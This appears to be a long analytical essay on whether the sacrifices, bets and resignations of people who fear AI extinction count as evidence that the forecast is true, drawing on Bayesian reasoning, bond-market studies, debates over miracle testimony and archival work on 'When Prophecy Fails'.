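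In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* specifies that Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He would therefore win even if an AI disaster had killed 99% of humanity, or an AI had taken power but left people alive. He would also win, in theory, if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world. If either man dies before 2030, the bet passes to his heirs.

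We can work out how likely Yudkowsky must have thought doom was for the bet to be worth taking. Suppose he could earn a 2% annual return on his money after inflation. He breaks even if the $100 he receives equals the present value of what he expects to repay, where *p* is the probability of doom by 2030:

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / 1.02^13

This gives a *p* of about 35%. The answer depends heavily on the return he could get elsewhere.

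| Annual return after inflation | Chance of doom by 2030 at which the believer breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

The last row is why Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, $100 doubles in 13 years anyway. The bet is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at 5.5% that he repays only if the world survives, but a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank at 3% after inflation, he would have done better to do that than to take the bet, however certain he was of doom.

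Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky thought. The stake was only $100, and he had another motive. Caplan had won all his previous public bets, and Yudkowsky insisted that the announcement mention that he was trying to use that record to save the world.

Refusing the bet would be even weaker evidence of a person's sincerity. At a 2% return, anyone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 below 35% should prefer Caplan's side. That includes most believers, even some who expect AI to kill everyone later in the century, so Caplan's willingness to bet doesn't show that he is as confident as he sounds. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% would have broken even on a repayment of about $130.

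In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, an activist who wants to pause AI development. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. The bet has less than four years to run, so if Colbourn can earn a 2% annual return on the money, he breaks even at about a 46% chance of doom. The implied interest rate is roughly 20% a year, which makes this bet harder to explain as a cheap loan. But Colbourn may think the publicity for his campaign is worth a few hundred dollars.

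Caplan added that he had never met a believer who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects to die soon. A 90% chance of doom within five years implies about a 37% chance of dying each year, which would make even credit-card debt worth taking on. A 20% chance over ten years implies only about 2.2% a year. That would justify paying slightly more interest than usual, but a believer who borrowed massively would have an 80% chance of having to repay it all.

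Even a very pessimistic believer might have good reason not to borrow money and spend it on pleasure. A card player with a losing hand plays as though the next card will be good, because the play matters only if it is. A believer who hopes to prevent the catastrophe may likewise plan for the futures in which people survive, where they will need savings and a good reputation.

Cowen has asked why believers don't bet in financial markets. The blog Strange Loop Canon describes two common replies. One is that believers did act, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and the other is that markets can't price an event nobody can foresee. Buying Nvidia shares is good evidence that someone expected AI to advance, but hardly evidence that they expected it to kill anyone, because a person who expects AI to make everyone rich would buy them too.

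### What interest rates say about investors

Some economists have looked for signs of these beliefs in the whole market instead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save. The same is true of people who expect AI to make them so rich that their present savings won't matter. In either case people would lend less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues use a standard equation:

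*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is how much people discount the future (including for the chance that they won't live to see it), *g* is expected economic growth and *σ* is how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022 the American government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% after inflation, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly wrong.

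They found almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, but some on how people act when they expect to live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less.

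Beliefs about death can change how people plan, but a moderate p(doom) would raise interest rates only slightly. If every investor accepted a 10% risk per decade, *ρ* would rise by about one percentage point. Many other things move interest rates by that much, so the equation is much more useful for ruling out near-certain doom or explosive growth than for detecting Hubinger's forecast.

Later evidence is harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If each release had made investors expect doom or rapid growth, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with Metaculus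 forecasters moving their date for general AI earlier.

In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to 2.9 points. For that to be the whole explanation, investors would have to have started with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, unless other news was raising it between releases. Andrews and Farboodi find the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations.

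For example, AI might make wealthy people richer, and they might put much of the gain into safe bonds. Kung and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would bring in more tax and so make government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors fully accounted for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 points. But the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Another complication, which Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

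These movements, whatever their cause, are almost no evidence of whether a particular believer is sincere. Bond prices reflect the views of investors with trillions of dollars, and a few thousand worried researchers couldn't move them much even if they spent everything they had. An individual believer may also have good reasons to save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which AI does people's jobs and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Someone who gives that future a 60% chance and extinction a 20% chance might sensibly save more than a sceptic.

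### Pensions, children and jobs at AI companies

Critics often accuse believers of living as if they didn't expect a catastrophe. Whether the charge is fair depends on how likely a believer thinks a catastrophe is and how soon they expect it.

Suppose someone has $2,000 a month to divide between spending now and saving for a pension, and would save half of it if AI posed no danger. In a simple textbook model (with logarithmic utility and no other reason to favour the present), the best amount to save is 2,000 × *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* is the chance of surviving to spend the savings.

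| Chance that AI kills the saver before retirement | Monthly saving |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 |
| 10% | $947 |
| 20% | $889 |
| 95% | $95 |

An outside observer couldn't tell that a believer was saving 11% less than they otherwise would have. If an employer matches pension contributions, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would be foolish to turn the money down. Paying fully into a pension is much harder to reconcile with believing you have a 95% chance of dying before retirement, though such a person might be saving for the remaining 5%, or for a partner who doesn't share the belief.

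Having children depends more on a person's values. Before modern medicine, close to half of all children died before adulthood, and parents loved and raised them anyway, though many had little choice about having them. A prospective parent who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing their child might decide against having one, or might decide that an 80% chance of a full life, and some good years even in the worst case, is enough, so neither choice shows what they believe. Having a child would be harder to explain if the parent were nearly sure that everyone would die within five years.

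Wennerberg is troubled by believers' calm. He accepts that AI safety researchers are sincere, but says he would be out of his mind if he thought there was a 10 to 50% chance of extinction next year. He contrasts the researchers' dry, careful posts with the protesters of Stop AI, some of whom lived in homeless shelters to devote themselves to the cause. But Hubinger's forecast, if spread evenly, comes to about 1% a year. An American man of about sixty already has roughly that chance of dying in a given year, and most such men don't panic. Extinction would be far worse than one man's death, but people's fear doesn't rise in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Shlegeris's 20% for a single year is closer to what Wennerberg describes, though it includes disasters that most people would survive.

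The charge is most serious when believers help to build the technology they fear. Hubinger, for example, leads alignment work at a company that builds some of the most powerful models. His position is consistent if he thinks the company would carry on without him and that his work makes the result safer. To use invented numbers, if a researcher who joins such a company lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%, that saves eight million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But if the researcher's work mainly helps the company to sell its models and move faster, the risk might rise to 20.1%, and the belief that AI could cause extinction would be a strong reason to leave.

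People with high salaries and valuable shares also have a motive to believe the more flattering of these estimates. That is a reason to check their reasoning about the effect of their work, but it doesn't show that they are lying about the danger. Some believers have resigned and given up equity, which at least rules out the simplest financial motive.

If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or 20%, that belief should most clearly affect choices that require little sacrifice and might reduce the danger. We would expect them to support safety rules even when their own employer objects, give some money or time to preventing the catastrophe, and refuse work that they think makes it more likely. Doing none of these things would be a stronger reason to doubt their sincerity than paying into a pension.

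## How much sincere belief says about the truth

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* concluded, as many readers must have, that a warning is harder to dismiss when someone gives up money to make it.

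That conclusion depends on an argument with two steps.

1. Coxon gave up a lot, so he probably believes the forecast.
2. He believes the forecast, so it is probably true.

People's commitment to a forecast can be strong evidence that they believe it but weak evidence that it is true. Harold Camping's followers were so sure the world was about to end that they turned down as much as $500 payable after the predicted date, but the prediction was wrong.

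### What a sacrifice adds to a belief

A commitment is an action that fits a belief and would be a sacrifice for someone who did not hold it. We can calculate how much a commitment should change a reader's mind. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 60% of the people in some group would believe the catastrophe forecast if it were true, and 30% would believe it if it were false. Learning that a member believes it then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that 5% of believers would make a certain sacrifice, such as resigning from a well-paid job, but only 0.05% of non-believers would. A sacrifice is therefore 100 times as likely from a believer, which makes it excellent evidence of sincerity. Its value as evidence for the forecast is much smaller:

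probability of the sacrifice if the forecast is true = (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.0005) = 0.0302

probability of the sacrifice if the forecast is false = (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.7 × 0.0005) = 0.01535

likelihood ratio = 0.0302 / 0.01535 = 1.97

A reader who had given the forecast a 5% chance should now give it about 9%. The table shows how this estimate changes as the sacrifice grows and fewer non-believers would make it.

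| Non-believers who would make the sacrifice | Chance that the person is sincere | Likelihood ratio for the forecast | Reader's probability for the forecast, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as many as believers) | 31.5% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 82% | 1.73 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 98% | 1.97 | 9.4% |
| 0.005% | 99.8% | 2.00 | 9.5% |

However large the sacrifice, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 2, because at best it proves that the person believes the forecast, and that belief has a ratio of only 2. Someone already sure that Coxon meant what he wrote should not change their estimate on learning about the shares.

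The limit holds only if the forecast's truth affects whether people make the sacrifice solely by affecting who believes the forecast. A sacrifice can be more informative if the people with the best evidence are the ones who make it. Suppose 8% of believers would resign if the forecast were true, because some of them would have seen alarming results, but only 4% if it were false. The ratio then rises to about 3.9. To judge whether a resignation is this informative, an observer has to ask what the person saw.

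The most important numbers in the example are the 60% and the 30%, because their ratio measures how well the group distinguishes true forecasts from false ones. If members would believe the forecast equally often whether it was true or false, the ratio would be 1, and even a member's death for the cause would be no evidence that the forecast is true.

### Hume, Paley, Nietzsche and the McGrews

Philosophers have argued about this inference for centuries, mostly in connection with Christian miracles. In the chapter "Of Miracles" in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. To make an event with a prior probability of one in a million as likely as not, the testimony must be about a million times more likely if the event happened than if it didn't. Hume did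 not think sincerity could make testimony that strong, because a religious enthusiast may imagine seeing something that isn't there, or may knowingly repeat a falsehood to serve a holy cause.

An AI catastrophe wouldn't break any law of nature, so believing a forecast of one requires weaker evidence than Hume demanded for miracles. Evidence that is 19 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false would move a reader from 5% to 50%. But Hume's remark about enthusiasts still applies, because someone who sincerely thinks AI is dangerous may be tempted to state a higher number or an earlier date than they believe, to get people to act.

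William Paley, an English clergyman, answered Hume in *A View of the Evidences of Christianity* (1794) by arguing that the original witnesses of the Christian miracles had spent their lives in labour, danger and suffering because of what they reported. He asked readers to imagine twelve honest and sensible men who said they had seen a miracle, and who each chose to die rather than confess to a fraud. He thought no sceptic would refuse to believe them. Historians doubt many of the later accounts of how the apostles died, but Paley was right that such a sacrifice is strong evidence against fraud, since few people will die for a story they know they invented.

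Paley's argument works best for people who claim to have seen something. A witness who says that a man rose from the dead is lying, mistaken or right, and suffering for the claim makes lying much less likely. People who forecast an AI catastrophe are reporting a conclusion, since nobody has seen a superintelligence kill anyone. If the forecast is false, it is probably mainly because they reasoned badly, and their willingness to sacrifice everything for it doesn't rule that out.

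In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Friedrich Nietzsche denied that martyrs had ever had anything to do with truth. He considered their deaths a misfortune because they won people over to the cause, and he thought that dying for an error does not make it less of an error. He was right about that, but wrong to deny any connection with truth. If people are even slightly more likely to be convinced of true things than of false ones, a sincere belief is some evidence that the thing believed is true, and so is an action that proves the belief sincere.

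Timothy and Lydia McGrew quantified Paley's side of the debate in *The Argument from Miracles* (2009). They considered thirteen disciples who, in their view, had been willing to die for their testimony that Jesus rose from the dead. They judged each man's testimony a thousand times as likely if the resurrection had happened as if it hadn't, and multiplied the thirteen ratios to get 10^39. They then multiplied by 100 for the testimony of the women who found the tomb empty and by 1,000 for Paul's conversion. The combined ratio was 10^44, enough to overcome a prior probability of one in 10^40.

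Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the testimonies are independent. This means that, once we assume the event happened or assume it didn't, one man's testimony makes another's no more or less likely. The McGrews recognised this and argued that some influence among the disciples need not weaken their case. Critics find the assumption implausible for close companions who talked to one another for years. Suppose there was a one in 10,000 chance that a shared cause, such as a vision that one disciple described to the rest, would have convinced all thirteen even if the event hadn't happened. The combined likelihood ratio could then be at most about 10,000, and a fourteenth martyr would barely change it.

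It is easy to make the same mistake with AI researchers by treating their resignations as independent evidence. If ten of them resigned and each resignation were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 1,024, and a reader's probability would rise from 5% to 98%. But if one argument had convinced all ten, and it had a 60% chance of convincing them if the forecast were true and a 30% chance if it were false, the ratio for the whole group would still be 2.

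### When someone else's belief deserves more weight

A belief is better evidence when the believer has private information, a good record, independence from other believers and an interest in the belief being false. If an engineer who works at a dam suddenly moves his family out of the valley below, his neighbours have good reason to worry, because he may have seen a crack that they haven't. They should worry more if he has been right about dams before, if a second engineer who has never spoken to him has also moved away, and if he owns property in the valley that will lose value when people hear that he has left.

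If the dam's owners then publish the inspection reports, a neighbour who can understand them learns little more from the engineer's move. Yudkowsky made this point in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). An expert's opinion is evidence because experts tend to have good arguments. Once someone knows the argument and can judge how good it is, learning that an expert accepts it adds nothing. He admitted that in practice the expert's opinion always keeps some value as evidence, because the expert may know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and an outsider may misjudge the argument.

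Yudkowsky has published his case at book length, so by this principle readers have no reason to defer to his decades of commitment. A resignation by someone who accepts the same case is also weak evidence to a reader who has studied the case. Readers who can't judge technical claims about training still have reason to ask what experts believe, but the experts disagree.

In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, an essayist raises their estimate of the chance of disaster because of one person who they can't easily say has the biases they suspect in others. That is a sensible reason to raise an estimate, but how far to raise it depends on whether the person knows anything that isn't already public.

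### What Coxon knew and gave up

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He could see how quickly new models were improving and hear how the people building them talked. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic use the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time". He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private.

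If he is right, that is good evidence that these warnings are not marketing, since people have no customers to impress in a private conversation. But it is again only evidence that people are sincere. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that it would have to cut corners later. His private information was therefore about the pace of progress and the mood of his colleagues, not about what a superintelligence would do.

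His sacrifice was real, but the press sometimes oversimplified it. He gave up Anthropic shares that he didn't yet own and kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford University on 9 November, he agreed that the OpenAI shares were "blood money" and said he liked money. People ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised to donate the full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise is weaker evidence of conviction than the resignation, because by then he also had a damaged reputation to repair. He has not disclosed what the shares are worth, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

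Keeping his OpenAI shares, like paying into a pension, was very weak evidence of whether Coxon believed the forecast. While he held them for himself, his call for a possible temporary ban on improving AI went against his financial interest, because a ban would probably have reduced their value. At Stanford he also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have achieved more by staying to do safety research, which is a doubt about how to reduce the danger rather than whether it exists.

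### Hubinger, Kokotajlo and Hinton

Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, so he is better placed than Coxon to know how well the company can control its models. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post in which he agreed with Coxon. His admission there that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and is "not clearly on track" to have one, deserves the most weight. He was reporting on his own field, and he would be unlikely to admit this if a good plan existed. His figure of more than 10% deserves less weight because it also depends on how soon someone builds a superintelligence, what it does and how people respond. In a later post, quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he said he thought the risk from present models was low.

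It is less clear whether Hubinger was speaking against his own interest. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. Thomas Dekeyser, who wrote a history of people who refused new machines, argues in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that talk of extinction helps companies that need enormous investment, because it suggests their technology will change everything. That may be true of talk about AI's power, but an admission that a company doesn't know how to control its future products is unlikely to help sell its shares and could support the case for regulation. We don't know which effect was larger, so the post shouldn't gain much credibility for candour or lose much for self-interest. Hubinger kept his job, and he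 isn't known to have given up anything that would make his testimony stronger evidence.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the policy and let him keep them, but his refusal is still evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose them when he made it. However, it mainly shows that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI. Someone who thought the company was dishonest might want that freedom even if they considered extinction very unlikely.

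Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting record is a better reason to listen to him than the sincerity of his belief. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, he foresaw much of the rise of chatbots and the growing cost of training them. He now expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027, according to thezvi. His record makes that forecast more credible, but it includes no test of whether such an AI would kill anyone.

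Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI's dangers. He was 75 and already wealthy, so he gave up little that he needed. But he helped invent the methods behind current AI, and he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Most people would rather believe that their life's work had been good for the world, so his view runs against a strong personal interest, though his warnings have also brought him a lot of attention. He became seriously worried late in his career, after decades of thinking that dangerous AI was far off. His worry is therefore more informative than that of someone who entered the field because they were already afraid.

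Axios gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction as 10 to 20%. His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, but hospitals still needed them long after that. He was wrong about timing and about how medicine works, which suggests caution about his forecasts of AI's effects on society but doesn't cast doubt on his understanding of neural networks.

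### Hunger strikers

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for weeks outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Two other men held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind's London office. Few people would risk their health for a cause they didn't believe in, so the strikes are stronger evidence of sincerity than most resignations.

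The strikes are weaker evidence for the forecast. The strikers hadn't learned anything inside the companies that the public didn't know. They had read and heard arguments that anyone could examine, so a reader who already knows those arguments should barely change their estimate because of the strikes.

A hunger strike also expresses a demand, which is different from a forecast. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981 to demand to be treated as political prisoners. They clearly wanted this badly, but people who agreed on the facts still disagreed about whether they should get it. Someone could likewise starve outside an AI company because they think even a 1% risk of extinction is intolerable. An observer who concluded from this that the risk is high would be confusing the strength of the person's moral view with the probability of extinction.

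### Selection into safety work

Many AI safety researchers worry about extinction, but people with that worry are much more likely than others to enter the field. In an invented example, 1,000 people study the case for AI catastrophe and 100 accept it. Half of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, as do 2% of the 900 who reject it. The field then has 50 believers and 18 sceptics. A journalist who surveyed the field would find that 74% of its experts accepted the case, though only 10% of the people who studied it did.

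Surveys of AI researchers may show a milder version of this effect. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers whose median probability for outcomes as bad as extinction was 5%. Among those who had thought a lot about the question, the median was 9%. Shariatmadari finds the difference worrying, and it would be if thinking about the question made people more pessimistic. But pessimists may simply think about it more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people for an estimate, assign some at random to study the arguments, and then ask everyone again. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration came closest to this, and the sceptics in it hardly changed their minds.

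Selection affects sceptics too. People who think extinction by AI is absurd seldom spend years studying it, so those who write about it at length may be unusually committed to dismissing it. Engineers who were frightened by AI may have refused to join the companies that build it, which would make their staff less worried than engineers in general. If so, the fear that Coxon heard at Anthropic is stronger evidence than the same fear at a safety charity. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and the company has attracted many people who were already worried.

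### Beliefs from the same source

The believers discussed here also had many chances to influence one another. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, but colleagues who read the same internal messages and talk to each other at work aren't independent witnesses. Hubinger lists Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute among his previous employers, so his fear and Yudkowsky's can't be treated as independent conclusions, though Hubinger has since done a good deal of his own research.

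Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes a column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI leaders' apocalyptic language comes from the Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky, and not from evidence that outsiders haven't seen. Singal replies that the community's odd habits are no reason to reject its claims. If Newport is right about where the language comes from, a reader should count the community's shared view as roughly one opinion, though that opinion could still be correct. Newport's theory explains Hinton's views less well, since Hinton came to his after a long career in academic research.

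Believers also share sources of funding. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the adversarial collaboration, also employed Joseph Carlsmith when he wrote his report on power-seeking AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his team there as investigating the beliefs behind the foundation's choice of causes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and the next round of such funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. The shared funding is a reason not to count each group the foundation supports as a separate confirmation, though it doesn't show that the foundation dictated anyone's conclusions. The dependence on share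 sales also means that organisations that warn about AI companies may have a financial interest in those companies doing well.

### Whether people who build AI are experts on extinction

The science writer Philip Ball wrote in Prospect that he was dismayed by how readily journalists assumed that Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. He argues that AI companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power. He also points out that some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades, so builders have misjudged their own technology before.

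Ball is right that building a language model doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. Different people are qualified to judge each of the forecast's premises. Engineers such as Coxon know about the pace of progress, and Hubinger knows whether present methods give developers reliable control. Neither has special knowledge of whether an AI could spread a pandemic across every continent or defeat an army, or how quickly governments would respond. Biologists, soldiers and historians would be better judges of those questions.

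The critics Ball prefers to hear from, linguists and cognitive scientists, face the same limit. They can say whether chatbots resemble human minds, but the forecast doesn't require that resemblance. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate, not the probabilities. But someone who accepts everything he says about the industry's myths still has to decide whether the forecast's premises are true.

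### The same tests for sceptics

Some prominent sceptics have more money at stake than any believer. Newport contrasted the Rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. Singal finds it silly to treat Huang as unbiased, since hardly anyone had more to lose from public alarm about AI. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively and expects bottlenecks that take years to overcome. Replit relies on Anthropic's models, so a halt to AI development could harm it. Masad also uses these systems every day, which gives him some relevant knowledge, though mainly of what they can do now.

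We can estimate how much an interest should reduce the weight of an opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who sells AI chips would call the risk tiny 95% of the time if it were tiny and 80% of the time if it were large. Their reassurance has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favour of a tiny risk. Suppose also that a safety researcher whose salary depends on public concern about AI would call the risk tiny 20% of the time if it were tiny and 5% of the time if it were large. The same reassurance from the researcher has a ratio of 4. A warning from the chip seller would likewise be much more informative than one from the researcher, because it goes against the seller's interest.

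People can also have a reputation at stake. Pinker has publicly dismissed the danger since 2018, and Alexander has publicly taken it seriously for at least as long. Changing sides would hurt either man's reputation, so neither man's persistence is much evidence for his view.

Sceptics' sacrifices are limited as evidence in the same way as believers'. If a researcher gave up a well-paid job at a safety institute because she had decided the danger was imaginary, she would show that she meant it. To judge whether she was right, other people would still need to know what had convinced her.

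### Why sacrifices persuade people anyway

In *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes an explanation for why people find sacrifices so convincing. People learn most of what they know from others, so they need protection against anyone who says things he doesn't believe. They can get some by watching what the speaker does. If a man says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe and then eats it, his action is more convincing than his words, because someone who thought it was poisonous would be unlikely to eat it. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays.

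In Henrich's mathematical model, this habit can sustain a belief and a costly practice together. People who see others make a sacrifice adopt the belief, and some of them then make the same sacrifice and convince the next generation. Under some conditions, the belief and practice can persist even if the practice benefits nobody and the belief is false. Henrich uses the theory to explain religious practices such as fasting, celibacy and martyrdom. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester later found that Americans were more likely to believe in God as adults if their parents had acted on their religion while raising them. That fits the theory, though parents who practise their religion may also pass on belief in other ways.

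People tend to trust a belief more when they see someone take a risk or make a sacrifice for it. This is reasonable when a man eats a mushroom he says is safe, because he has probably eaten others and survived. But sacrifice is poor evidence when the person making it has had no chance to find out whether the belief is true, as with beliefs about life after death or the behaviour of a machine that doesn't exist.

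Coxon's resignation may be an example of such a display. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributes the different response this time to the warning's reach and the political situation, not obviously to the argument. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before Mills reported that Coxon had given up his shares, so giving them up can't explain the initial response. But Coxon had already given up his job, and Hubinger had supported him while still working for the company they were both criticising.

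The same habit can make people too dismissive. When Coxon admitted at Stanford that he liked money, many people treated it as a reason to ignore his warning, though his admission didn't change the strength of the arguments for or against an AI catastrophe.

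## What doomsday groups did when the date passed

Most later studies of groups whose date for the end of the world had passed did not find what *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported, that believers explained away the failure and became more fervent. The book, by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, also seems to be wrong about the group it describes. Yet it is largely why many readers assume that believers react this way, and the same assumption lies behind the charge that people who fear AI belong to a doomsday cult.

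### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Laughead sent warnings to the press and lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

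Festinger and his colleagues read about Martin in a newspaper and joined the group, along with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. They wanted to test their prediction that committed believers would hold a belief more firmly and recruit harder after events had disproved it. They expected this only if five conditions were met.

1. The members believe the prediction deeply.
2. They have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo.
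3. It is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
4. The evidence against it is undeniable.
5. The members have the support of fellow believers.

Someone who has given up a job for a belief will find it painful to admit the belief was false, but can't deny that the flood didn't come. The psychologists thought such a person would look for an explanation and then try to win converts, because each one would make the belief seem more likely to be true.

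In the psychologists' account, the group waited at Martin's house on the night of 20 December, having practised a password and removed all the metal from their clothes, but no saucer came. Early the next morning Martin announced a new message, later called the Christmas message, which said that the group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now called the newspapers themselves, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols and hoped the saucers would still come. The psychologists treated this as a sharp rise in recruiting. They also suggested that a similar process might explain why the first Christians spread their faith so energetically after the crucifixion.

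### What Thomas Kelly found in the archives

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the psychologists' own observers' notes, transcripts and telephone logs, from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. He also read Martin's messages in a separate collection and the flying saucer magazines of the time.

The records show that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due on 21 December. In the spring of 1954, Martin's messages told her to spread the news and gather followers. She clashed with the local police over her efforts to recruit high school students. The book says that none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. On 18 December, Riecken himself noted that newspaper publicity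 had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

Kelly also found that the psychologists had classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to the house to sell cemetery plots. The book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book presents as energetic recruiting. An observer who visited on Christmas Day reported no recruiting.

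The group soon broke up. In 1955, a year before the book appeared, Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prophecy or the Christmas message.

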